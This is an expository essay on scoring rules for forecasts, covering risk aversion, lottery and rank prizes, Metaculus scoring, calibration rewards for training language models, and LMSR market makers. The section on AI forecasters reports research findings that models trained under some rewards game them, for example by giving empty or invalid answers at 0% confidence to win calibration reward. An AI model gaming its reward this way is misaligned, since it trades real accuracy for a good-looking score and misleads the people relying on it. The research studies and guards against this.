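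All of this assumes a forecaster who cares only about her average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how caution changes her report. Under the Brier payment, a forecaster who believes an event has a 75% chance and reports 75% receives $93.75 if it happens and $43.75 if it doesn't, for an average of $81.25. If she reports 50%, she receives $75 either way, so a cautious enough forecaster will report 50% despite believing 75%.

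Liu and Saona assume that a forecaster has exponential utility, so a payment of *z* dollars is worth −*e*^(−θ*z*) to her, where θ measures her aversion to risk. Only the product of θ and the payment range affects her report, so doubling the range has the same effect on it as doubling her risk aversion. The table is for a forecaster with θ = 0.01, who would accept $38 for certain in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing. The last two columns use the rule that pays the maximum for naming the right outcome, and assume that research moves her probability from 50% to either 25% or 75%.

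| Maximum payment | Her Brier report if she believes 75% | Value of research to her | Value if she were risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 74% | $2.53 | $2.50 |
| $100 | 68% | $26 | $25 |
| $1,000 | 55% | $69 | $250 |

At modest stakes, caution slightly raises the value of research, because knowing more makes her payment less risky. At high stakes the value levels off, and for this forecaster it never exceeds $69.31, however much the sponsor offers. Raising the cap to encourage more effort therefore makes a cautious forecaster's Brier reports less honest, and eventually it stops increasing her effort.

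A sponsor who knows the forecaster's risk aversion, θ, can correct the payments. A rule is proper for this forecaster exactly when replacing each payment *s* with its utility, −*e*^(−θ*s*), gives a rule that is proper in the ordinary sense. The sponsor can therefore design a proper rule in units of utility and convert it back into dollars. This doesn't work if the sponsor doesn't know θ. Liu and Saona prove that, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%, the only fixed payments that keep forecasters honest at every level of risk aversion are those that ignore the report or depend only on which outcome it calls more likely.

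### Paying in lottery tickets

An older remedy keeps the prize fixed and uses the score to set the chance of winning it. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, trace the idea to work by Roth and Malouf in 1979. In Hossain and Okui's version, the sponsor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the forecaster's Brier penalty is below that number, so her chance of winning is 1 minus the penalty. Because there are only two possible payments, she does best by maximizing that chance, however cautious she is, and she maximizes it by reporting her belief.

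The method needs a bounded penalty because the chance of winning cannot fall below zero. Once the penalty exceeds the largest number the sponsor can draw, a worse forecast does not reduce that chance any further.

Hossain and Okui tested the method on 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students knew how many balls of each colour an urn held and reported the chance of drawing a particular colour, once for a lottery payment and once for a Brier payment in money. The root-mean-square error was about 10 percentage points with the lottery and 13 with money. More risk-averse students shifted their reports towards 50% under the money payment but not under the lottery. Reports under the lottery were still not fully honest. When the true chance rose by 10 points, reports rose by about 9.2 points with the lottery and 8.4 with money.

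Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people were less honest when shown exactly how their reports affected their chance of winning a prize. They told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn, such as 80%, and asked them to report it for a chance to win $8. All the students heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the exact chance of winning attached to each report, and 41.5% of its reports differed from the probability given, compared with 21.7% in a group that did not see those chances. In another group, which learned the chances gradually from feedback, false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

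The false reports in the fully informed group leaned towards 50%. If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time. Reporting 70% wins 83% of the time, but raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The student gives up one percentage point, worth 8 cents, for what feels like insurance. Measured risk aversion did not predict who did this. A calculator that combined the two chances of winning into one reduced the rate of false reports to 32.5%, so difficulty with the arithmetic probably explains some of them.

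Hossain and Okui's result is consistent with this one, since lottery payments may work better than money payments and still distort reports. Danz and colleagues found a similar pattern when the Brier payment was in money, with false reports rising from 25.6% to 39.2% when people saw the payoff numbers. This is awkward for sponsors, because people were most honest when they took it on trust that honesty paid. That trust may not last among professional forecasters, who have good reason to work out the payments themselves.

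### Prizes for rank

Many forecasting contests pay whoever gets the best score. Because the payoff then depends on rank, a proper score no longer guarantees honesty. Suppose ten people compete on five unrelated questions, each with an 80% chance of "yes", and the lowest total Brier penalty takes the prize. Nine of them report 80% on every question. If the tenth does the same, all ten tie and she gets a tenth of the prize. If she reports 100% on every question, her expected penalty rises from 0.16 to 0.20 a question, but she has a 33% chance of winning the whole prize, which happens if all five answers are "yes".

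*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) describes the same temptation in real contests. Someone from the forecasting site Metaculus commented that having more than 20 questions would probably make the chance of winning with extreme forecasts extremely small. In the example, with 20 questions, the expected share from reporting 100% falls to about 8%, which is less than honest reporting earns, but reporting 90% earns about 23%. The example makes exaggeration look easier than it is, because real rivals don't all give identical forecasts. Still, it suggests that lengthening a contest deters wild exaggeration sooner than mild exaggeration.

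Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled a forecaster who cares about both her own score and beating a rival. Even under a proper scoring rule, she generally does best by reporting a probability closer to 0% or 100% than she believes.

Witkowski and colleagues proposed a remedy that again uses lotteries. For each question, the organiser raffles one point among the *n* contestants. Each contestant's chance of getting it is 1/*n* × (1 + her score − the average score of the others), with scores between 0 and 1, and whoever collects the most points wins the prize. On a single question, her chance of winning rises linearly with her score, so she does best to report honestly. In the example, reporting 100% instead of 80% would lower her chance of the point from 10% to 9.6%. Honest reporting also remains best over many questions if contestants regard the outcomes as independent.

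Awarding points by lottery leaves much to luck. A forecaster whose Brier penalty is 0.04 better than that of nine equal rivals has a 10.4% chance of winning each point, against just under 10% for each rival. Her expected lead over any one of them would reach one standard deviation only after about 10,000 questions. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* notes the same tension in lottery prizes generally, since a flat payout gives people little reason to work and a steep one brings back the reason to exaggerate.

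### How two platforms score forecasts

Metaculus says it uses the log score because that score is more sensitive to events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, which it particularly wants to forecast. According to its *Scores FAQ*, yes-or-no forecasts must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, which bounds the penalty without making the rule improper. Its tournaments use the Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Someone who gave 80% to what happened, when everyone else gave it 60%, scores about +29. The worst possible score is −691. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open, and a forecaster scores zero for any time before her first forecast.

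Subtracting other people's scores from a forecaster's own does not affect her honesty on a single question, because she can't control their scores, but Metaculus's prize formula can affect it. Her share of the prize money is proportional to the square of her total Peer score, and she gets nothing if the total is negative. Metaculus also considered making prizes proportional to the total, and says it wanted to balance rewarding the best forecasters with encouraging people to take part.

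Squaring a forecaster's total rewards gambling, because a certain total of 100 gives a square of 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 gives an average square of 20,000. The average square equals the square of the expected total plus the variance. If questions are independent, a good forecaster's expected total grows in proportion to their number, so its square soon outgrows the variance. This is why Metaculus can call the method "essentially proper" for a large enough tournament. The reasoning doesn't apply to a forecaster who expects a total near or below zero. A total of −500 pays her the same as zero, so she has little to lose by exaggerating. Metaculus has also stopped paying prizes below $50, which gives someone on course for $40 another reason to gamble.

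The basketball statistics site Cleaning the Glass uses the Brier score instead. According to its *Predict Scoring FAQ*, the site compares each user's latest forecast with the crowd's median forecast every hour. Early forecasts on long questions can gain or lose the most points.

Both platforms let people see how they compare with the crowd, and copying the crowd takes little effort. On Metaculus the median forecast beats most individuals, so someone who copies it can earn a positive Peer score without doing any research. Many Metaculus tournaments hide the median for an opening period to prevent this. Peer scores also discourage sharing information. They add up to zero on each question, so a forecaster who tells her rivals something useful raises their scores and lowers her own.

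## Bounded and unbounded scores in training AI forecasters

Developers can also use scoring rules to train AI forecasters, using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning instead of as a basis for payment. The developer has a language model answer the same question several times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. Over thousands of questions, these adjustments push the model towards the answers that earn the highest average reward. Under a proper scoring rule, those answers are the most accurate probabilities the model can reach from its information.

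The size of each adjustment depends on the gaps between scores, so two proper rules can affect learning differently even though they have the same ideal answer. Suppose an event happens after the model forecast it at 40% in one attempt and 60% in another. The two Brier penalties differ by 0.20 and the two log penalties by 0.41. If the forecasts had been 1% and 10%, the Brier gap would be 0.17 and the log gap 2.30. The pair near zero therefore has almost six times as much influence on the model as the other pair under the log score, but about the same influence under the Brier score.

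### When the model chooses the answer

Developers often train models on questions with known answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then scores as well as a well-founded answer, and there is no extra penalty for a confident mistake. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state an answer and its confidence *q*, the probability that the answer is right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, so a right answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*².

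Under this reward, a model that reports its confidence honestly does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, its expected reward is *p*(1 − (1 − *p*)²) − (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*. The model could make a perfect forecast by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence, but it would earn 0, which is less than the expected reward for any answer with some chance of being right.

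With a log penalty in place of the Brier penalty, the expected reward is *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). A nonsense answer still earns 0, but many honest answers now earn less than 0.

| Chance the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier version | Expected reward, log version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
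| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log version, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns a higher expected reward than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. When that chance is below 27%, increasing it lowers the expected reward.

Damani and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding this. A right answer earns λ, and S(*p*, 1) and S(*p*, 0) are the penalties for stating confidence *p* in an answer that turns out to be right or wrong. If the model reports honestly, its expected reward changes with *p* at the rate λ − S(*p*, 1) + S(*p*, 0). A more accurate answer therefore never has a lower expected reward as long as S(*p*, 1) − S(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p*. For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no λ is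 enough.

A bounded penalty is sufficient only if the reward for a right answer is large enough. If the Brier penalty were twice as heavy and λ stayed at 1, the expected reward would be 2*p*² − *p*, and nonsense would have a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. A log score that allows only confidences from 0.1% to 99.9% would meet the condition if the reward for a right answer were at least 6.9.

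The condition limits only the penalty for giving a right answer with no confidence, because S(*p*, 1) − S(*p*, 0) is largest at *p* = 0. Confident mistakes can still carry an unlimited penalty. For example, the mirror image of MacKay's earthquake payment has a penalty of 1 − *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) − *q* for a wrong one. With λ = 1, the expected reward is *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which rises steadily from 0 to 1.

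*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects RLCR to the idea that a penalty is a sum over decisions. A hypothetical user accepts the model's answer only if its confidence is at least *t*, gaining 1 − *t* if the answer is right and losing *t* if it is wrong. The RLCR reward is exactly twice the user's average result over all values of *t* from 0 to 1. A nonsense answer with 0% confidence gets zero reward because every such user ignores it.

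### What the models learned

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size.

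| Reward used in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other question sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

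RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, its error was 0.21, which is large for anyone relying on the stated confidence. A second model that judged the answers of a model trained only for correctness did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but its error on the unfamiliar questions was 0.24.

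The Brier-only model shows how a bounded score can fail. It gets no reward for being correct, so λ is 0 and the expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*). An answer that is certain to be wrong therefore gets the same reward as one that is certain to be right, and is much easier to produce. The model started from the correctness-only model, which had 63% accuracy, and ended up perfectly calibrated by giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

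Training with the log version did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, but it did in a simpler experiment, where the model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. After training with the log version, the model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence on almost every question. With the Brier version, it was right 34.4% of the time. The instructions told the model that it could give the invalid answer if it was unsure, so it did not have to discover that option itself, which may explain part of the difference from HotpotQA.

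Damani and colleagues think that collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) later used a wider family of rewards, in which the reward for a right answer can vary with confidence, and found that models exploited confidence rewards on practical datasets.

Another way to protect accuracy is to keep the reward from affecting the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions, then trained only the confidence it attached to each finished answer. They used a log reward with no bonus for correctness, yet accuracy stayed at 63% while calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02. The same model's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but did not improve on common-sense questions. Damani and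 colleagues tried the same separation with a Brier reward, and it also prevented the collapse.

### Five proper rules compared

A yes-or-no question about a future event also prevents the nonsense trick, because the model cannot choose what it is forecasting. Open-ended questions let the model choose its answer again. For these questions, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) uses a reward that combines accuracy with an adapted Brier score, as RLCR does.

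Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B separately under each of five strictly proper scoring rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. The questions were about news events, with deadlines 7 to 90 days away, and the model saw only articles published before the forecast date. There were 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, and the answer was "yes" to a little over a quarter of them.

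The five rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from a family of rules by Buja and colleagues, which assigns weights to decision thresholds. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to thresholds around 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds around 50%. In the table, lower is better for the first three measures. The ranking measure is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, so random guessing scores 0.5. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model produces.

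| Reward used in training | Brier penalty | Log penalty | Calibration error | Ranking | Average tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
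| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rules improved the forecasts. The log and Brier versions each did best on the score they trained on, but their Brier penalties differed by only 0.0005, compared with an improvement of about 0.021 over the original model.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into changes in bias, noise and information. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low, noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, and information is the part of the forecasts that tracks what happens. The log and Brier rewards each cut the estimated Brier penalty by about 10%, and lower bias accounted for roughly 6 percentage points in each case. Under the log reward, less noise contributed another 2.6 points and more information contributed 1.3, while under the Brier reward, less noise contributed 0.4 and more information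 contributed 3.7.

The difference could matter in use, because averaging several forecasts can remove much of the noise and keep the information. Someone who acts on a single forecast can't do this, and so has more reason to want low noise. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts on each question, the Brier version's penalty fell by 0.0038 and the log version's by 0.0026.

For most of the rules, these results come from a single training run and could change with different random choices. Turtel and his colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each. The log version had a slightly better average Brier penalty, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the two tied on ranking. The three Brier runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the difference between the two averages. The contrast in noise and information, however, persisted across the repeated runs.

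The reward may not have caused that contrast directly. The Brier version produced more than twice as much text per forecast as the log version, and longer reasoning could add both information and noise. Longer answers were not always more accurate, however, since Beta(8,8) produced the longest answers and the worst forecasts of the five.

The experiment also did not test an unbounded log score; all five rules it compared were bounded and differed in shape. Turtel and his colleagues raised every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered every forecast above 99.9% to 99.9%, so the log penalty could not exceed about 6.9. Some limit of this kind is necessary in practice because each adjustment to the model depends on the average reward of eight attempts at the same question, and a single 0% forecast for an event that happened would make that average minus infinity.

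### Rescaling the rewards

A proper reward can still train a model to report the wrong probabilities if the training method rescales the reward. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dropped the division to keep the adjustments proportional to the Brier penalty, and Damani's and Turtel's groups dropped it too.

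Ye and colleagues worked out how dividing by the standard deviation affects the forecasts. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's attempts cluster around 10%. The attempts' Brier penalties differ about nine times as much if the event happens as they do if it doesn't. This offsets the event being nine times as likely not to happen, which keeps the forecasts near 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the ninefold difference. By Ye and colleagues' formula, which assumes a large group of attempts, training then pushes the forecasts towards about 1.2%. Switching to the log score does not help, because the log penalties have the same ninefold ratio.

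Their experiments used AlphaBet, a system in which the model GLM-4.5-Air searches a news archive and forecasts the same event on several dates. They trained it with a Brier reward on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. On 230 later events, most with more than two possible outcomes, its Brier penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626, where 2 is the worst possible score. The share of forecasts that gave the highest probability to the actual outcome rose from 41.6% to 50.5%.

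To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same sets of articles. The trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower. The articles it had found lowered either model's penalty by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

In a separate comparison, they trained versions with and without the division:

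| Reward | Brier penalty with division | Brier penalty without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The division raised the penalty by about 0.09 under either reward, while choosing log instead of Brier raised it by about 0.015. The division did not significantly change how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the damage. The log results need qualifying because this log reward had a one-sided floor of the kind that makes the rule improper. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) also reports that training with a proper score can degrade calibration in practice.

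### Rare events

These experiments are weak evidence about how well a trained model would forecast events with a chance of 1% or less. The calibration measures sort forecasts into ten groups, and the lowest covers everything from 0% to 10%, so a model could confuse 0.1% with 5% and still show little error. The Brier score also barely detects such mistakes. Forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.000081 to the average penalty. Even if every test question had this error, the increase would be only about a sixtieth of the spread between Turtel and colleagues' three Brier runs.

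A Brier reward therefore does little to teach a model the difference. A log reward does more, but its large penalty comes only when the event happens, which is about once in every 1,000 such questions if the true chance is one in 1,000. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes it, and for a rare event that outcome is nearly always "no".

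The log experiments also limited the log score in the range where it differs most from the other scores. Turtel and colleagues' reward treated all forecasts below 0.1% the same. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model could state its confidence only as a whole number from 0 to 10, with 0 counted as 0.1%. Its best report for any belief below about 2.2% was 0, so the reward could not train it to distinguish 2% from one in a million. Beta(2,8) favours low probabilities, but not very low ones. It places only 0.3% of its weight on thresholds below 1%, compared with 1% for the Brier score.

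A useful test would need many questions about rare events, because it would take roughly 500 independent ones just to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

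## Market makers with a limited loss

A sponsor who scores ten forecasters separately pays ten times and gets ten different probabilities. An exchange produces a single price, but only if people are willing to trade with each other. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) describes an exchange where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody will take the other side of her bet, so her information never reaches the price. This can happen even when several people have private information. Milgrom and Stokey proved in 1982 that rational traders who have already hedged their risks should refuse to bet against each other, because one can gain only what another loses.

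Hanson's automated market maker, the LMSR, avoids both problems because its operator always offers to trade and expects to lose money.

### Paying for improvement

An LMSR trader receives the score of her new probability minus the score of the one she replaced. Let *s*(*p*) be the score, counted as a reward, that a probability *p* earns once the outcome is known. If three traders move the market from *p*₀ to *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the operator pays

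(*s*(*p*₁) − *s*(*p*₀)) + (*s*(*p*₂) − *s*(*p*₁)) + (*s*(*p*₃) − *s*(*p*₂)) = *s*(*p*₃) − *s*(*p*₀).

The intermediate scores cancel, so the operator pays only for the total improvement on the opening forecast, however many traders contributed to it.

A trader has no control over the score she replaces, so she maximizes her expected payment by maximizing her own expected score, which she does by reporting her belief. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, state this result for a "myopic" trader, one who considers only the current trade. It does not cover a trader who moves the price to mislead others and plans to trade again.

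### From scores to shares

Most traders would rather buy shares than state probabilities, and the operator can offer the same bets as shares. Each share on outcome *i* pays $1 if *i* happens. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of these shares traders hold, and *C* the total they have paid for shares on all outcomes. If *i* happens, traders as a group gain *q*ᵢ − *C*. In the scoring version they gain *b* ln *p*ᵢ plus a constant set by the opening price, where *b* is the dollar value of one unit of score.

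Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, find the share version by setting the two equal. This gives *p*ᵢ = e^((*q*ᵢ − *C*)/*b*). The prices of all *n* outcomes must add up to 1, which determines *C*:

- cost function: *C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))
- price of outcome *i*: *p*ᵢ = e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))

A trader pays the difference between *C* after her purchase and *C* before it. Suppose *b* is $100 and a yes-or-no market opens at 50%. Buying 100 "yes" shares costs $62.01 and raises the price to 73.1%. If the event happens, the shares pay $100 and she gains $37.99. In the scoring version, moving the probability from 50% to 73.1% earns 100 × ln(0.731/0.5), which is also $37.99.

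### Why the operator's loss has a maximum

If outcome *i* happens, the operator loses *b* ln(final price of *i*) − *b* ln(opening price of *i*). The final price cannot exceed 1, so the loss is at most *b* ln(1/opening price of *i*). If all *n* outcomes open at the same price, the maximum loss is *b* ln *n*.

In general, the most an operator can lose is the highest possible score minus the opening score, so limiting the loss requires a scoring rule with a ceiling. The log score has a ceiling of zero, which limits the operator's loss even though the score has no floor. The missing floor affects only traders. A trader who pushes the price of the actual outcome towards zero loses money to whoever corrects it.

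A market built on the Brier score also limits the market maker's loss. Chen and Pennock give the maximum as *b*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is less than *b* for any number of outcomes *n*.

### The cost of subsidizing rare events

An event that opens at a low price can cost the operator far more than one that opens at 50%. In the table, *b* is $100. The last column assumes that the opening price is the true probability and that traders eventually become certain of the answer.

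| Opening price | Maximum loss if the event happens | Maximum loss if it does not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69.31 | $69.31 | $69.31 |
| 10% | $230.26 | $10.54 | $32.51 |
| 1% | $460.52 | $1.01 | $5.60 |
| 0.1% | $690.78 | $0.10 | $0.79 |

Hanson showed that this expected loss is *b* times the entropy of the opening probabilities, a measure of how uncertain they are. The operator's expected loss is also the traders' expected profit. At an opening price of 0.1%, the operator must be able to pay $691, but traders who discover the answer can expect to earn only 79 cents in total. To make $500 of conclusive research worthwhile, the operator would have to raise *b* to about $63,000 and risk losing $437,000. If the opening odds were even, the operator could offer the same expected profit by risking only $500.

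Research that only shifts the probability earns less. According to the LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a trader's expected profit from learning something is *b* times the average reduction in entropy. In the earlier example, where research moves a probability of 1% to either 0.1% or 5%, the expected profit is $1.31 if *b* is $100.

The operator could cap the loss at $69 by opening every market at 50%. But if an event had a one-in-1,000 chance, the first trader could expect to earn about $68.50 for moving the price to 0.1%. The operator would have spent almost the whole subsidy on information that everyone might already have had. The first trader would also take over the risk, since she would lose $621 if the event happened.

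Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) point out in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* that earlier work mostly treated the maximum loss as a single number, without considering the prices at which the operator spends it. In the LMSR, the expected remaining subsidy depends on the current price just as the expected total subsidy depends on the opening price. A market that opened at 50% and has fallen to 0.1% has only 79 cents of expected subsidy left.

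Other designs spend more of the subsidy near 0% and 100%. A constant-product market maker holds "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two quantities fixed. If it opens at 50% with the same $69 maximum loss, it still has $4.38 of expected subsidy left at 0.1%. But its price is easier to move near 50%, where about 2.8 shares shift it by one percentage point, compared with 4 in the LMSR. Chen and Pennock proved that no market maker with smooth prices and equal treatment of all outcomes can make its price harder to move everywhere without raising its maximum loss.

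### How far one trader can move the price

A trader's budget limits how far she can move prices in the LMSR. If she can lose at most $100 and *b* is also $100, she can divide the probability of the outcome she bets against by at most *e*, or about 2.72. If an event's price is 10%, she can bet against it and lower the price to 3.7%. If she bets on it instead, she can cut the probability that it does not happen from 90% to 33%, which raises the price to 67%.

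| Starting price | Lowest price for a $100 risk | Highest price for a $100 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 64% |

The limit is therefore uneven. One person with $100 can make a 1% risk look like a 64% risk, but cannot make it look as low as 0.3%. The limit also depends on the total money spent rather than on who spends it, so two accounts with $100 each can push a 10% price down to 1.4%.

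Other traders have a strong incentive to reverse a false alarm. If someone pushes the price from 10% to 67%, a trader who believes the probability is 10% expects to earn $71 by moving it back. But she has to risk $190, nearly twice what the first trader risked. Correcting an overpriced rare event is less attractive, because a trader who moves a price from 1% to 0.1% risks $230 to gain at most 91 cents.

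These limits hold only if traders pay what they owe. In the earlier example, one trader moved the market from 50% to 2% and a second moved it to 98%. The operator paid $67 because the first trader's $322 loss covered most of the second's $389 gain. If the first trader had only $50 and went bankrupt, the operator would pay $339. Hanson therefore requires each trader to set aside enough collateral to cover her largest possible loss before she trades.

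The simplest rule is to accept only cash as collateral, but this can stop traders from undoing their own bets. A trader who starts with $100 and pushes the price from 10% to 67% will end up with $290 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Moving the price back would cost her $190 if the event happened. The $290 would cover that, but she has no spare cash, so a cash-only rule would block the trade. Hanson instead allows any trade that leaves her solvent in every outcome. With many linked questions, checking this can require too much computation, so he suggests that the trader could supply a proof that her bets are covered, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one.

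### Cautious traders

Risk-averse traders stop buying before the price reaches the probability they believe, because each further purchase adds to their risk. Chen and Pennock give a formula for the price at which a risk-averse trader no longer wants to buy or sell. It multiplies her probability for each outcome by the value to her of an extra dollar if that outcome happens, then rescales the results to add up to 1. As she buys "yes" shares, she becomes richer if the event happens and poorer if it does not. An extra dollar is then worth less to her if the event happens than if it does not, so the price she is willing to pay falls.

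For a trader with exponential utility, the formula has a simple solution. Let *L* be the log-odds of her belief, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), let *L*₀ be the log-odds of the price she finds, and let θ be her risk aversion. If she starts with no shares, she leaves the price at log-odds of

(*L* + θ*b* *L*₀) / (1 + θ*b*).

The cautious forecaster from Liu and Saona's model (θ = 0.01) might believe an event has a 50% chance and find it priced at 10%.

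| *b* | Operator's loss if the event happens and traders become certain | Price she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $23 | 45% |
| $100 | $230 | 25% |
| $1,000 | $2,303 | 12% |

A larger subsidy rewards the forecaster more for her information, but the price reveals less of it because she must bet more to move the price by the same amount. Chen and Pennock also proved that the LMSR itself behaves like a trader with exponential utility, a risk aversion of 1/*b*, and an initial belief equal to the opening price. When *b* is $100, the forecaster and the market maker are equally risk-averse, so the log-odds of the final price are halfway between theirs.

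More traders can make up for individual caution. With *b* at $100, a second trader with the same belief and risk aversion would move the price from 25% to 37%, and a third to 43%. Hanson suggests that an operator could also pay in lottery tickets, but these did not remove the pull towards 50% in Danz and colleagues' experiments.

### Quantities with no natural limit

The formula *b* ln *n* requires a finite number of outcomes. A market on a quantity such as damages in dollars could let traders bet on any interval, with each share paying $1 if the outcome falls inside it. In *Betting on the Real Line*, Gao, Chen and Pennock (2009) extended the LMSR to such bets and found that the operator's loss has no maximum.

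The log score of a continuous forecast is the logarithm of its density, the probability per unit of the quantity. A density can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough range, so the score no longer has the upper limit that capped the operator's loss. Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 100, the market opens with every value equally likely, and *b* is $100. If traders become certain that the outcome lies within a particular interval of width 1, the operator loses $461. Each further tenfold narrowing of the interval adds $230 to the loss.

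Gao and Chen (2010), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Continuous-Outcome Market Makers*, showed that this is not a peculiarity of the log score. They proved that no market maker can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- It sets prices with a smooth cost function. No price is negative, and a share covering the whole range always costs $1.
- Traders can bet on any interval, however narrow.
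- A bet on the whole range returns exactly what it cost. Gao and Chen prove that, given the first condition, this is equivalent to paying $1 a share if the outcome falls in the chosen interval and nothing otherwise.
- The cost of a fixed number of shares changes continuously with the width of the interval and approaches zero as the interval shrinks to a point.
- Buying shares in an interval always raises its price, so the price never reaches $1.
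- The operator's loss has a maximum.

In the proof, a trader knows the outcome and has a fixed budget. She picks a payoff, say $1,000, and looks up the cost of 1,000 shares in an interval that contains the outcome. If she cannot afford them, she tries narrower intervals that still contain the outcome. The cost approaches zero as the interval shrinks, so she can eventually afford the 1,000 shares. She could have picked any payoff, so the operator's loss has no limit.

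In the LMSR example above, a trader who spends $10 can receive $1,000 if she correctly names an interval about 0.0005 wide. To receive $2,000 for the same $10, she needs to name one about 0.00000002 wide.

A minimum width for bets doesn't prevent this. Suppose every bet must cover at least 10 units. A trader who knows that the outcome is 40 can in effect buy the interval from 39.99 to 40.01 by buying a share of "below 40.01" and a share of "above 39.99", and selling a share of the whole range for $1. If the outcome lies in that interval, both shares pay and she keeps $1 after settling the one she sold. Otherwise, only one share pays, and it exactly covers what she owes. Gao and Chen add that several people could split these trades between them, which would make the pattern hard to detect.

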